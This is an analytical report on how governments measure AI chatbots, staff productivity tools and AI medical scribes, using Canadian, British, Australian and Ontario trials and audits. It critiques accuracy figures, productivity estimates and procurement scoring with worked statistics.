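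The published accuracy figures probably don't come directly from this formula. The Experience Office reported that errors fell from 6% to 5% when accuracy rose from 94% to 95%, so an "accurate" answer seems to be one in which the experts found no error. A "golden" answer has to be fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 94% of the scored answers were accurate but only 66% were golden, so more than a quarter were accurate but not golden.

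Such answers may have lacked a link to the right page. In the third trial, the experts' most common criticism was that the link led to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed. Someone who follows such a link has to start searching again.

### The three trials

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
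| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Web pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Answers scored | 800 or about 229 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Golden | 66% | 80.5% | Not published |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The rise in golden answers is the most impressive result. Even if experts scored only 229 answers in the first trial, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 8 to 21 percentage points. The one-point rise in accuracy between the same trials could easily be due to chance.

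The team also changed which questions people could ask. According to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025), 12% of questions in June 2025 were only one or two words long. In July the team began blocking very short questions. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260 because longer questions were often confusing or manipulative. These limits may be sensible, but they removed some of the hardest questions from the test, which could account for part of any later improvement.

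### Which answers did the experts score?

The Experience Office gives conflicting figures for how many answers experts evaluated in the first trial. It reports 800, which would be 45% of the total, but later gives the share as 13%, or about 229 answers. Only the smaller number is consistent with its figure of 30% for all three trials together.

The third trial's sample of 1,155 is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. The standard error is √(0.967 × 0.033 / 1,155), or about 0.53 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about one point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 95.7% to 97.7%.

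That interval assumes a random sample, and the Experience Office doesn't explain how the experts chose which answers to score. In the second trial, the website invited visitors at random, but that doesn't make the scored answers a random sample. In the third, four partner departments evaluated at least 25% of the questions about their own content. If they tended to pick questions they knew well, the unscored answers could be worse. If 10% of the 2,067 unscored answers had errors, for example, accuracy across the whole trial would be 92.4%, well below the interval.

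Software supplied 174 of the 1,155 scores. According to Fast, it converts answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds new answers similar to ones experts have scored, and gives them the same ratings. This saves experts from marking the same answer repeatedly. But two answers can differ only in a date, and that date may determine whether an answer is right.

These scores can't have changed the result much. About 38 of the 1,155 answers contained errors. If the software passed all 174 answers it scored, the experts found all 38 errors in the other 981, which gives an accuracy of 96.1% for the answers they scored. Automatic scoring could affect the result more if the team used it for most answers, so experts should first rescore a random sample of those answers without seeing the software's ratings.

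Another reason to separate new questions from familiar ones is that a test full of common questions will overstate how well AI Answers handles unusual ones. In Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a team member explains that the system draws on earlier golden answers when it writes new ones, which should help the next person who asks a common question.

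### Why did positive feedback fall?

While accuracy rose, the share of positive feedback fell from 88% to 77% and then to 65%. The Experience Office points to "the shift to more complex partner topics" in the third trial, when it placed invitations on pages about topics such as employment insurance and public service pensions. That could plausibly explain the fall to 65%, but not the earlier fall from 88% to 77%. And if the topics were harder for the system, accuracy should have fallen too. Instead, answers on these topics may have been less likely to satisfy people, because someone asking about a late payment wants to know about their own payment.

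The team could test this with data it probably already has. AI Answers was available on the Contact page in both the second and third trials. If feedback from that page stayed about the same while the overall figure fell, the new topics are a good explanation. If it fell there too, something else was lowering it. The team could also compare feedback on the same kind of question, such as how to sign in, across all three trials. A fall in the share of golden answers in the third trial would suggest that the answers themselves had become less useful.

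The number of people who gave feedback also matters, but the Experience Office hasn't published it. The drop from 77% to 65% could be chance if each trial had 100 responses, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if each had 300.

User feedback is a good indicator of whether people felt helped but, like complaints, a poor one of accuracy. The pensioner with the cheques can tell whether the reply addresses the problem, but not whether it's true. An agency therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as user feedback, with a minimum score for each.

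### What the scores leave out

Some people give up before they get an answer. In the second trial, some users didn't seem to scroll down far enough to reply when AI Answers asked them for more detail. A request for more detail contains no false statement, so an expert could reasonably rate it as accurate even if the person never got an answer. The agency should report how many conversations end without one.

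Some people act on a wrong answer. If 3.3% of the 3,222 answers in the third trial contained errors, about 106 answers were wrong. Some of the people who received them may have clicked "Yes" when the page asked whether the answer was helpful, then found out weeks later that they had sent the wrong form. The service avoids storing personal details, which protects privacy but makes these people hard to trace. The team could ask users to volunteer for a follow-up a month later.

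Accuracy scores also don't measure whether someone needed help from a person instead. Telling someone to sign in and check the status of their claim may be correct, but it doesn't help if they have already done so and the status hasn't changed for two months.

Canada.ca's federal design guidance, *Iterative design for AI help applications*, defines success by how many people report that the application solved their problem and by ratings of its accuracy. It suggests giving users of an AI tool a version of the site's Task Success Survey and comparing them with people who used only the web pages. This comparison could mislead because the two groups may differ from the start. People who try the AI may already have failed to find the answer on the page.

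A fairer comparison would randomly assign half the people who click on the invitation to AI Answers and the other half to the ordinary search. If AI Answers raised the share who solved their problem from 55% to 65%, a survey of just under 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team has compared AI Answers with ChatGPT, which scored about 56% on a standard set of questions, but without AI Answers most people on Canada.ca would search the site, phone or visit an office.

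### Equal quality in English and French

According to the draft blog post, a federal service "needs to provide equal quality in both official languages". In early tests, answers were wrong more often in French, and the model sometimes invented French web addresses by translating the English ones. The team now has the model write each answer in English, then translate it into French, with a link to a French page.

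In the third trial, AI Answers was 96.9% accurate in English and 96.1% accurate in French. The Experience Office describes this as rare consistency, because French "typically shows 20% higher error rates", but it doesn't specify whether that means 20% more errors or an error rate 20 percentage points higher. If it means percentage points, the result is excellent. If it means 20% more errors, AI Answers did no better than is typical, because its error rate was about 26% higher in French (3.9%) than in English (3.1%).

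The gap in accuracy could be limited in the same way as gaps in false positive rates, by requiring its whole confidence interval to fall between, say, −2 and +2 percentage points. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of the scored answers, roughly 290, were in French. On that basis, the interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of French to 3.3 points in favour of English, so the trial neither proves equal quality by this standard nor shows a real difference. If answers in the two languages were in fact equally accurate, the team would need to score about 1,700 in each to have an 80% chance of passing.

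Experts should judge the French text that people read, since translation mistakes don't appear in the English draft. They should also compare the share of golden answers, because an invented link may leave a French speaker worse off even if every sentence is correct.

There is less evidence for other languages. In the second trial, experts scored 94 answers in 22 unofficial languages and found results similar to those in English and French. That's about four answers per language, too few to tell whether the service works for, say, Arabic speakers.

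### AI Answers after January 2026

AI Answers was still in trials in mid-2026. A July conference session, FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), described four public trials with more than 8,000 questions in total and said experts from 15 departments had scored at least 30% of the answers. It reported 96.7% accuracy, the same as in the third trial, and gave no separate result for the fourth. It also reported 76% positive feedback, which is close to the average of the three earlier figures and so does not show how much positive feedback had fallen.

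As of February, the service was expected to launch in the financial year ending in March 2027 (Canada.ca, 2026). The draft blog post lists defined accuracy thresholds among a public service's requirements but gives no numbers. Before launch, the team could set thresholds by requiring the lower bound of the confidence interval to be at least 95% for accuracy and 80% for golden answers, in a random sample with enough answers in each official language.

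### GOV.UK Chat

Britain has gone further and opened its own service to the public. GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models to answer questions with information from the government's website. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the chatbot's official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release on 26 March. By the official launch, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, who had to opt in to use the chatbot, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The government planned to explore a version for the website later.

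Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out six criteria:

- whether the answer sticks to the GOV.UK pages the system retrieved
- whether it addresses the question, and how often the system answers at all
- whether its facts are correct
- whether it includes all the necessary details
- whether the system performs consistently
- whether it avoids inappropriate content

Developers test each change with automated measures, including a language model that acts as a judge. Experts also review conversations, and software monitors the live service and flags possible problems for people to check. Each change should improve results on at least one of the six criteria without worsening any other. This is a good rule because it prevents the team from unknowingly trading accuracy for speed or completeness. However, the team has published no minimum score for any criterion.

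The facts are checked against GOV.UK itself, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated page can pass. Canada has departmental experts score answers, which can reveal such errors. While scoring, staff at the employment department discovered that their own web pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms.

The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and 641 people later asked 2,670 in the app pilot. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

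Canada's 96.7% doesn't show that its service is better, because British assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers they rated inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The British figure may therefore be closer to Canada's golden share, which was 80.5% when the team last published it. The Government Digital Service measures correctness and completeness separately, so it could publish both to show how often the chatbot tells people something false.

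The GOV.UK Chat team publishes an answer rate, which Canada doesn't. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The two figures should be reported together because the team could raise the accuracy score by having the chatbot decline more of the difficult questions.

The evidence on usefulness is much weaker. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful (confidence interval about 60% to 86%) and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people responded, and they may not be typical. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot can't offer. The team hopes eventually to transfer these users to the right department.

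Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, and people were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster ones. The team has kept the slower answers because it puts accuracy first. Showing text as the model writes it would feel faster, but the team would have to redesign the safety checks, which currently cover the whole answer before anyone sees it.

Outside testers have been less enthusiastic about the chatbot's accuracy than its developers. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), reports that the group asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026 and got mixed results. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) summarises the group's view that the chatbot helps point people to the right guidance but its accuracy may still be limited. This view isn't a measured error rate, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure. A service can also do well across all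 topics but badly on tax.

More outsiders could now run such tests because the Open Data Institute (ODI) has released the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of how well language models answer citizens' questions. Even a small test can reveal a serious problem. Canada's auditor general asked the tax agency's chatbot six questions and it answered two correctly, as an MP reminded a minister in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca.

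## Productivity: from minutes saved to public benefit

Agencies also justify AI by the staff time they expect it to save, as in many entries in Canada's federal AI Register. Productivity is the amount of useful work an office gets from its staff and money. Governments find it hard to measure because most public services have no price, so trials of AI assistants have usually relied on staff estimates of the minutes they saved.

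### The steps from use to benefit

For an AI tool to benefit the public by saving staff time, staff have to use it, it has to shorten their tasks, and they have to complete more work as a result. The work also has to be good enough, and the public has to gain something worth more than the tool costs.

| Step | Possible measure | How it can improve without the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of staff who use the tool each week | Staff use it for tasks that it doesn't speed up |
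| Time saved per task | Timed work with and without the tool | The saved minutes go on checking, or are too scattered to use |
| Work completed | Cases closed per week | Staff close more cases but make more mistakes |
| Quality of that work | Share of closed cases with an error | Letters improve, but applicants wait just as long |
| Public benefit | Waiting time, correct payments, cost per correct decision | |

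Suppose the invented benefits office can draft 240 letters a day with its new tool instead of 200. If the supervisor has time to sign only 200, applicants wait as long as before. If the office hires a second supervisor and all 240 letters go out, but the share with an error rises from 2% to 5%, the number of wrong letters increases from 4 to 12 a day.

### Use as a target

Use is the easiest step to measure because the software records it. Use is also rising quickly. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that 68% of respondents had used generative AI at work. In Britain, the share had risen from 22% in 2023 to 55%.

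A usage figure means little without the period it covers. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) counted about 80% of licence holders as active, meaning they had used the assistant at least once in the previous 30 days. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) that about 64% of its licence holders used Copilot in an average week, but only 30% on an average working day.

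In Ontario, the main reason for a usage target is security. The province has approved only one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps what they type within the government's secure environment. The Auditor General of Ontario found that Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI websites between April and August 2025. The other 94% went to sites without that protection, some of which may store what staff enter and use it to train models. The ministry in charge tracked Copilot Chat use but had set no target. The auditor recommended that the ministry set one, act to reach it and report the results to management every month.

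There is a good case for this as a security policy. A caseworker who pastes an applicant's medical letter into an unapproved chatbot may expose it to outsiders. If the ministry only blocked such sites, staff with no alternative might use their own phones.

However, Copilot Chat's share of use is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose staff send 6 queries to Copilot Chat for every 94 to other sites. If they triple their use of Copilot Chat without cutting back elsewhere, its share rises to 16% (18 out of 112), but 94 queries still go to less secure sites. A better target would limit how much staff send to unapproved sites. The ministry's monitoring software already tracks the size of the queries and files that staff send to AI websites.

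The ministry later reported that about 23,000 of its roughly 55,000 staff, or 42%, used Copilot Chat each month, but the auditor hasn't verified this figure. It can't be compared with the 6% because it counts people rather than use, so someone who opened the chatbot once in a month counts as much as someone who used it every day. The ministry also reported blocking high-risk AI websites, which reduces the danger more directly.

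None of these figures shows a productivity gain. Staff could meet a usage target by having Copilot Chat rewrite emails that were already clear, and managers judged on adoption would have a reason to encourage this (Goodhart's law). An agency can reasonably set a usage target for security reasons, but it needs separate evidence to claim that the tool saves time.

### How much time do staff save?

The British cross-government trial produced the best-known figure, a saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

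The trial had no comparison group, and the 26-minute figure comes entirely from users' own estimates. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that it couldn't identify how staff spent the time they saved. The UK government nevertheless described the result in a press release as "a significant productivity boost". The survey supports only the claim that most respondents thought Copilot saved them time.

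In November 2024, 300 staff at the Department for Business and Trade kept diaries, usually for a week, of each task they used Copilot for. They recorded how long the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. To account for wasted work, analysts replaced the claimed saving with a loss equal to the time spent if someone hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

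| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each average by the number of times people reported the task gives a total of about 1,390 hours saved before the deductions and 600 after, a fall of more than half. Spread over 300 people and five working days, 600 hours is about 24 minutes a day each, close to the cross-government figure. But only 32% of licence holders took part in the diary study, and most of those were volunteers for the pilot. The deductions may also be too large in some cases, since a meeting summary can be useful even if nobody would otherwise have written one.

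To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised two reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while the others scored 5. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diaries had shown a substantial time saving.

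Each comparison involved only five or six people, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. The Department for Business and Trade concludes that the observations and diaries show similar trends and that bias probably had little effect. That is too generous, given that the two conflict on data analysis. The method is still the best of any in these trials because it measured both time and quality, whereas a survey of minutes saved would have counted the inaccurate slides as a success.

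The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. Measuring productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation, and the researchers collected little data on it, so they may have missed a gain. In interviews, some staff said they had moved on to more strategic work, while others had attended training or taken a lunchtime walk. Some benefits had little to do with speed. Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and a user with a hearing disability found meetings less tiring. An agency could reasonably pay for the tool for these benefits alone, but it should then test for them.

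### Two Australian evaluations

Australia's trial was similar in design to the British one. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 56 agencies received about 5,765 licences, and the participants were volunteers. Only a third used Copilot daily. Participants estimated that it saved them up to an hour when summarising, searching for information or writing a first draft. Checking and editing the output offset some of the savings, and up to 7% of participants reported that Copilot added time to an activity.

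About 65% of the managers surveyed reported higher productivity in their teams. This is weak confirmation, because 61% of managers in one of the surveys couldn't confidently identify work that Copilot had helped to produce.

The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff over 14 weeks. It reports improvements in basic administrative work but no clear evidence that the department's work got better. The evaluators suggest that the trial may have been too short, and that Copilot's effect is hard to trace because several people revise a document before it is final. They recommend an experiment once the product is mature.

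### A comparison group

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published by the UK Department for Work and Pensions in January 2026, compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. The evaluators chose their statistical tests before collecting the data, so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

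The 19-minute figure isn't comparable with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, because it is the average of survey estimates for eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe, since only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour a day when asked directly.

The estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. Users and non-users differed by 10 minutes before any adjustment, and by 11 or 12 after the evaluators allowed for things like grade, age and job. When they also allowed for interest in AI, the difference rose to 19. The evaluators suggest that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide some of Copilot's effect. That is possible, but staff reported their original interest after months of using Copilot, and people who liked it may have remembered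 being keener than they were. The 95% confidence intervals before and after this adjustment, 9 to 14 minutes and 17 to 22, don't overlap, so the choice of adjustment matters more than chance variation in who answered.

| Trial | Licences | Comparison group | How evaluators measured time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | None | Survey | 26 minutes saved a day |
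| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | A few colleagues | Diaries and 11 observed sessions | From 0.6 hours lost to 1.3 saved per task |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 2,535 staff, not chosen by lottery | Surveys | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks |
| Digital Transformation Agency | About 5,765 | None | Surveys | Up to an hour saved on some tasks |
| Australian Treasury | 218 | None | No direct measure | No clear evidence of better work |

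None of the five reports a change in the number of completed cases or in how long the public waits.

Experiments can avoid many of these problems. In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, a trial registered for August and September 2024, each participant was to do four fictional public service tasks, using AI on two chosen at random. Outside public servants would grade the answers. This design separates the tool's effect from its users' enthusiasm, but it can't show how an office's output changes when people use the tool every day.

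Private-sector experiments suggest that AI tools can make workers more productive. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites one in which an AI tool raised the productivity of customer support workers by 14% on average. In another, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time and produced better work. Government offices may get less from the same tools if their delays come from missing evidence or slow approvals.

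### More activity, less extra output

In software development, a large gain in activity can produce a much smaller gain in output. British government developers said AI coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, although the government acknowledged that they may have overestimated.

Even if the estimate is right, time saved on coding doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Suppose a team with a coding assistant writes twice as much code but makes only 25% more releases. Each release then takes 1.6 times as much code as before, and the gain measured in code is four times as large as the gain measured in releases.

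Some of the extra code might make existing software safer or easier to maintain, which a count of releases wouldn't show. Testing, review and decisions about what to build also take time, and faster coding does little to speed them up. A benefits office has similar limits, so an agency that counted drafted letters would probably overstate its gain, just as a software company would if it counted lines of code.

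### A worked example: 26 minutes and 1,000 staff

Suppose an agency gives 1,000 staff an assistant and each of them saves 26 minutes a day. Over 225 working days that is 97,500 hours, or the working time of about 58 full-time staff with 7.5-hour days. A business case might stop there, but the agency should make three deductions, each of which rests on an assumption:

- **Checking:** staff spend 6 minutes a day checking and correcting output that they didn't allow for in their estimates.
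- **Unused time:** only half of the remaining time goes into work that the agency needs.
- **Licence cost:** this equals 2.6 minutes a day. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official would have to move about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work to cover the cost. Pay and prices will differ elsewhere.

| | Minutes per person per day | Hours per year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
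| Reported saving | 26 | 97,500 | 58 |
| After checking | 20 | 75,000 | 44 |
| After unused time | 10 | 37,500 | 22 |
| After licence cost | 7.4 | 27,750 | 16 |

The result is still positive, but it is less than a third of the original figure and could be much lower. In the British trial, 7,115 of 20,000 licence holders answered the survey. If the others had saved nothing, the average for all licence holders would have been about 9 minutes, and deductions in the same proportions would leave only 1 minute after the licence cost. This assumption is deliberately extreme, since most licence holders used Copilot at least occasionally. The agency would also have to pay for training, which at five hours per person would take 5,000 hours in the first year.

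The example also shows why governments keep buying these tools despite the weak evidence. The licence is cheap compared with a salary, so even a small real saving of time is worth the price. But the 27,750 hours save the agency money only if it spends less on staff, overtime or contractors, and they shorten applicants' waits only if staff spend the time on their cases. The agency should decide which of these it expects before it buys the licences, because each needs a different test.

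### Testing for completed work

The agency could test whether the assistant increases completed work by assigning licences at random. If 2,000 caseworkers want the assistant and the agency has 1,000 licences, it can use its ordinary case records to compare staff who received one with those who didn't. The Department for Business and Trade came close to doing this. It gave about 30% of its licences to a random sample of staff, but did so to make the pilot more representative. Comparing their output with that of similar staff who weren't selected would have been a much better test than asking volunteers to estimate how much time they saved.

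Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a 7.5-hour day. If all of it went into casework, someone who normally completes 20 cases a week would complete about 21. If the weekly number varies between caseworkers with a standard deviation of 6, the agency would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one extra case a week. It could use fewer if it also recorded everyone's output before the trial.

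The same trial couldn't show whether the licence paid for itself. Thirteen minutes is about 0.6% of a working week, or roughly a tenth of a case. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 40,000 people in each group. An agency that sets "covers its cost" as the goal will therefore probably never be able to test whether it has met it, and should aim instead for a gain large enough for the public to notice.

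To measure the effect on waiting times, the agency would have to assign the assistant to some offices and not others, because everyone in an office works through the same queue. This requires more staff in total than assigning it to individuals for the same precision. For benefits claims, a workable criterion might be that, after six months, offices with the assistant decide claims at least two days sooner on average than offices without it, with the whole confidence interval for the time saved above zero. A blind check of a random sample of claims would also have to show that the error rate had risen by no more than half a percentage point. If the offices failed either test, the agency would not renew the licences on productivity grounds, even if staff believed the assistant had saved them time.

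## Procurement: weights, minimum scores and contract terms

To choose among bids, an agency buying an AI system needs scoring rules that combine its acceptance criteria for accuracy, security, price and much else into one decision. It also needs a contract that lets it keep testing the system after the purchase.

### Totals and minimum scores

A buyer can combine criteria by giving each a number of points and adding them up, which lets a bid's strengths offset its weaknesses. The alternative is to set minimum scores, so that a bid that falls short on one criterion can't make up for it on another. Suppose the fictional benefits office receives two bids for its letter-drafting tool.

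| | Maximum | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 12 | 34 |
| Security | 30 | 29 | 18 |
| Price | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| **Total** | **100** | **71** | **69** |

Bidder A has the highest total score because its system is cheap and secure, even though its letters are often wrong. If the office requires at least 24 points for accuracy, Bidder A is disqualified and Bidder B wins.

Letting a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another makes sense for things a buyer would willingly trade, such as a higher price for better staff training, but much less sense for anything the law guarantees. Minimum scores prevent this, but they exclude a bidder that misses one by a single point, however good the rest of its bid, and several strict minimums may leave no bidder at all. An agency can set minimums for the few qualities it has no right to trade away, then use total scores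 to choose among the remaining bidders.

### How Ontario scored AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved suppliers of AI scribes using a total score in which high marks on some criteria could offset low marks on others. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals have been able to buy them from a list of 20 approved suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the purchase in the May 2026 report that also criticised the tests of the province's online identity check.

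In the first stage, bidders declared that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to the second stage, where they could earn up to 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved suppliers | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 83 | 69% |
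| System security | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** | **76%** |

A supplier needed 371 points to join the list, and no criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A supplier that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security would lose 20 + 10 + 93 = 123 points, but could still score up to 407 and join the list.

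That bidder would need full marks on everything else, which is unlikely. But even an average approved supplier could have scored zero for both accuracy and bias controls and still passed, with 387 points.

A bidder can score zero on a criterion and still pass if the criterion is worth no more than the difference between the maximum score and the pass mark, which here is 530 − 371 = 159 points. Even if Supply Ontario had raised accuracy from 20 points to 150 by taking points from other criteria, a bidder with no points for accuracy could still have passed.

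Domestic presence, which covered things like local partnerships, ownership and the location of the head office, was much harder to do without. A bidder with no points for it needed full marks on everything else to reach 371. The average approved supplier earned 269 points on the other criteria, so it needed at least 102 of the 159 points for domestic presence. The location of a company's head office doesn't prevent errors such as the wrong drug name in a doctor's notes, though a province may have other good reasons to buy locally, such as jobs or easier enforcement of its contracts.

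### A test with two recordings

The 20 points for accuracy depended on two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Supply Ontario sent the same recordings to every bidder. The bidders ran them through their own systems and returned the notes, and medical professionals judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 approved products made mistakes:

- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", which nobody in the recording had mentioned.
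- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures are shares of products, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Every product was tested on the same two conversations, and a single unclear drug name could have caused all twelve errors. The auditor's report doesn't compare the results with notes that doctors write themselves, which also contain mistakes. Still, the results gave buyers good reason to test the products on more recordings before approving any of them.

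Two recordings are also far too few to show that a product is good. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in one in five consultations has a 64% chance of producing two clean notes. Two clean notes are good evidence only that a product gets at least 22% of notes right, by the arithmetic used for the benefits letters.

Bidders could also have tried more than once, because nobody watched them produce the notes. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but a bidder could still run a recording five times and submit the best result. If half of a product's notes contained errors, five attempts at each of the two recordings would give it a 94% chance of at least one error-free note for each. This makes the errors the evaluators found more worrying, since they may come from the bidders' best attempts.

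The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the products, "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors did occur during testing, and the audit doesn't show that any patient came to harm. But Supply Ontario approved all 20 products after seeing these notes, so the reply is reassuring only if the suppliers fixed the faults and someone checked the fixes.

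Doctors are the remaining safeguard. OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the provincial medical association, issued guidelines telling them to review every note, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm that they had. Review probably works better for catching wrong details than omissions. A doctor may spot the wrong drug, but will notice that a remark about depression is missing only if they remember the patient making it. Careful checking also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy a scribe. OntarioMD has reported that scribes cut paperwork time by 70% to 90%.

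### Taking the supplier's word

For much of the security assessment, Supply Ontario relied on self-attestation, which means accepting a supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement, without evidence. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside security audit report or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the documents. The rules let bidders offer a timeline for sending documents later, and a bidder that sent nothing lost points but could still pass.

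Where suppliers did submit audit reports, the evaluators checked whether the reports had arrived on time and whether the auditors had noted any exceptions, but not whether the reports covered the controls needed for AI risks. The evaluators also accepted suppliers' word that patient data stayed in Canada.

Bidders had to describe how they guarded against bias, but they did not have to submit test results, even though software that handles an accent badly could produce a wrong note. A bidder with a well-written policy and a product that fails with some accents could therefore outscore one with a better product and a shorter description. Supply Ontario could have tested the products by having people with different accents read the same script and comparing the number of errors in the notes.

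Self-attestation is quick and lets small companies bid before they have paid for an audit. A slow or very strict process also has risks, because health providers in Ontario may still buy scribes that aren't on the list. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a discussion of patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. Self-attestation can be a reasonable way to shortlist suppliers if the agency then checks the evidence of those it intends to approve.

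### Supply Ontario's reply

The auditor recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, accuracy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights. It argued that the mandatory criteria from the first stage also count, and that the combined weight of the two stages was appropriate.

This is a good argument in principle, because points can't offset a failure to meet a mandatory requirement. But in the first stage, bidders met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they did. All 20 made that declaration, including for the requirement on comprehensive notes, and 17 of them then left out key details.

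Supply Ontario accepted the second recommendation, which matters more because minimum scores, unlike weights, can exclude a bidder. However, it promised minimums for future purchases "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized", and didn't mention accuracy. A minimum score for accuracy would also need a better test, because with only two recordings, one unrepresentative note could exclude a good product or let a bad one through.

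The agency agreed to require bias test results in future and to consider live demonstrations. Contracts now require suppliers to provide an outside security audit every year. In its replies, the agency did not promise to repeat the accuracy test for the 20 products that doctors can already buy.

### NHS England's conditions

NHS England, which runs England's health service, instead sets separate conditions for the same kind of tool. A supplier must meet each one, so a local head office can't make up for a missing safety document. In a tender notice for its national registry of suppliers, NHS England required registration as a Class I medical device (the lowest-risk class), a current assessment against the NHS's criteria for digital products, and all the accompanying certificates. Suppliers also had to show evidence of benefit in the care setting where they proposed to sell.

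Under the April 2025 guidance, hospitals and clinics should also appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess the effects on data protection, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The registry opened in January 2026. It listed 19 suppliers by March, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026).

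The English system relies on suppliers' statements more than this list suggests. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's summary of the July 2026 guidance, describes the registry as self-certified and the device registration as required "where applicable". Suppliers can use case studies or reports as evidence of benefit, so a company could meet that condition without measuring how often its product's notes are wrong. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lists guidance on evaluation and monitoring among the documents still to come in 2026 and 2027.

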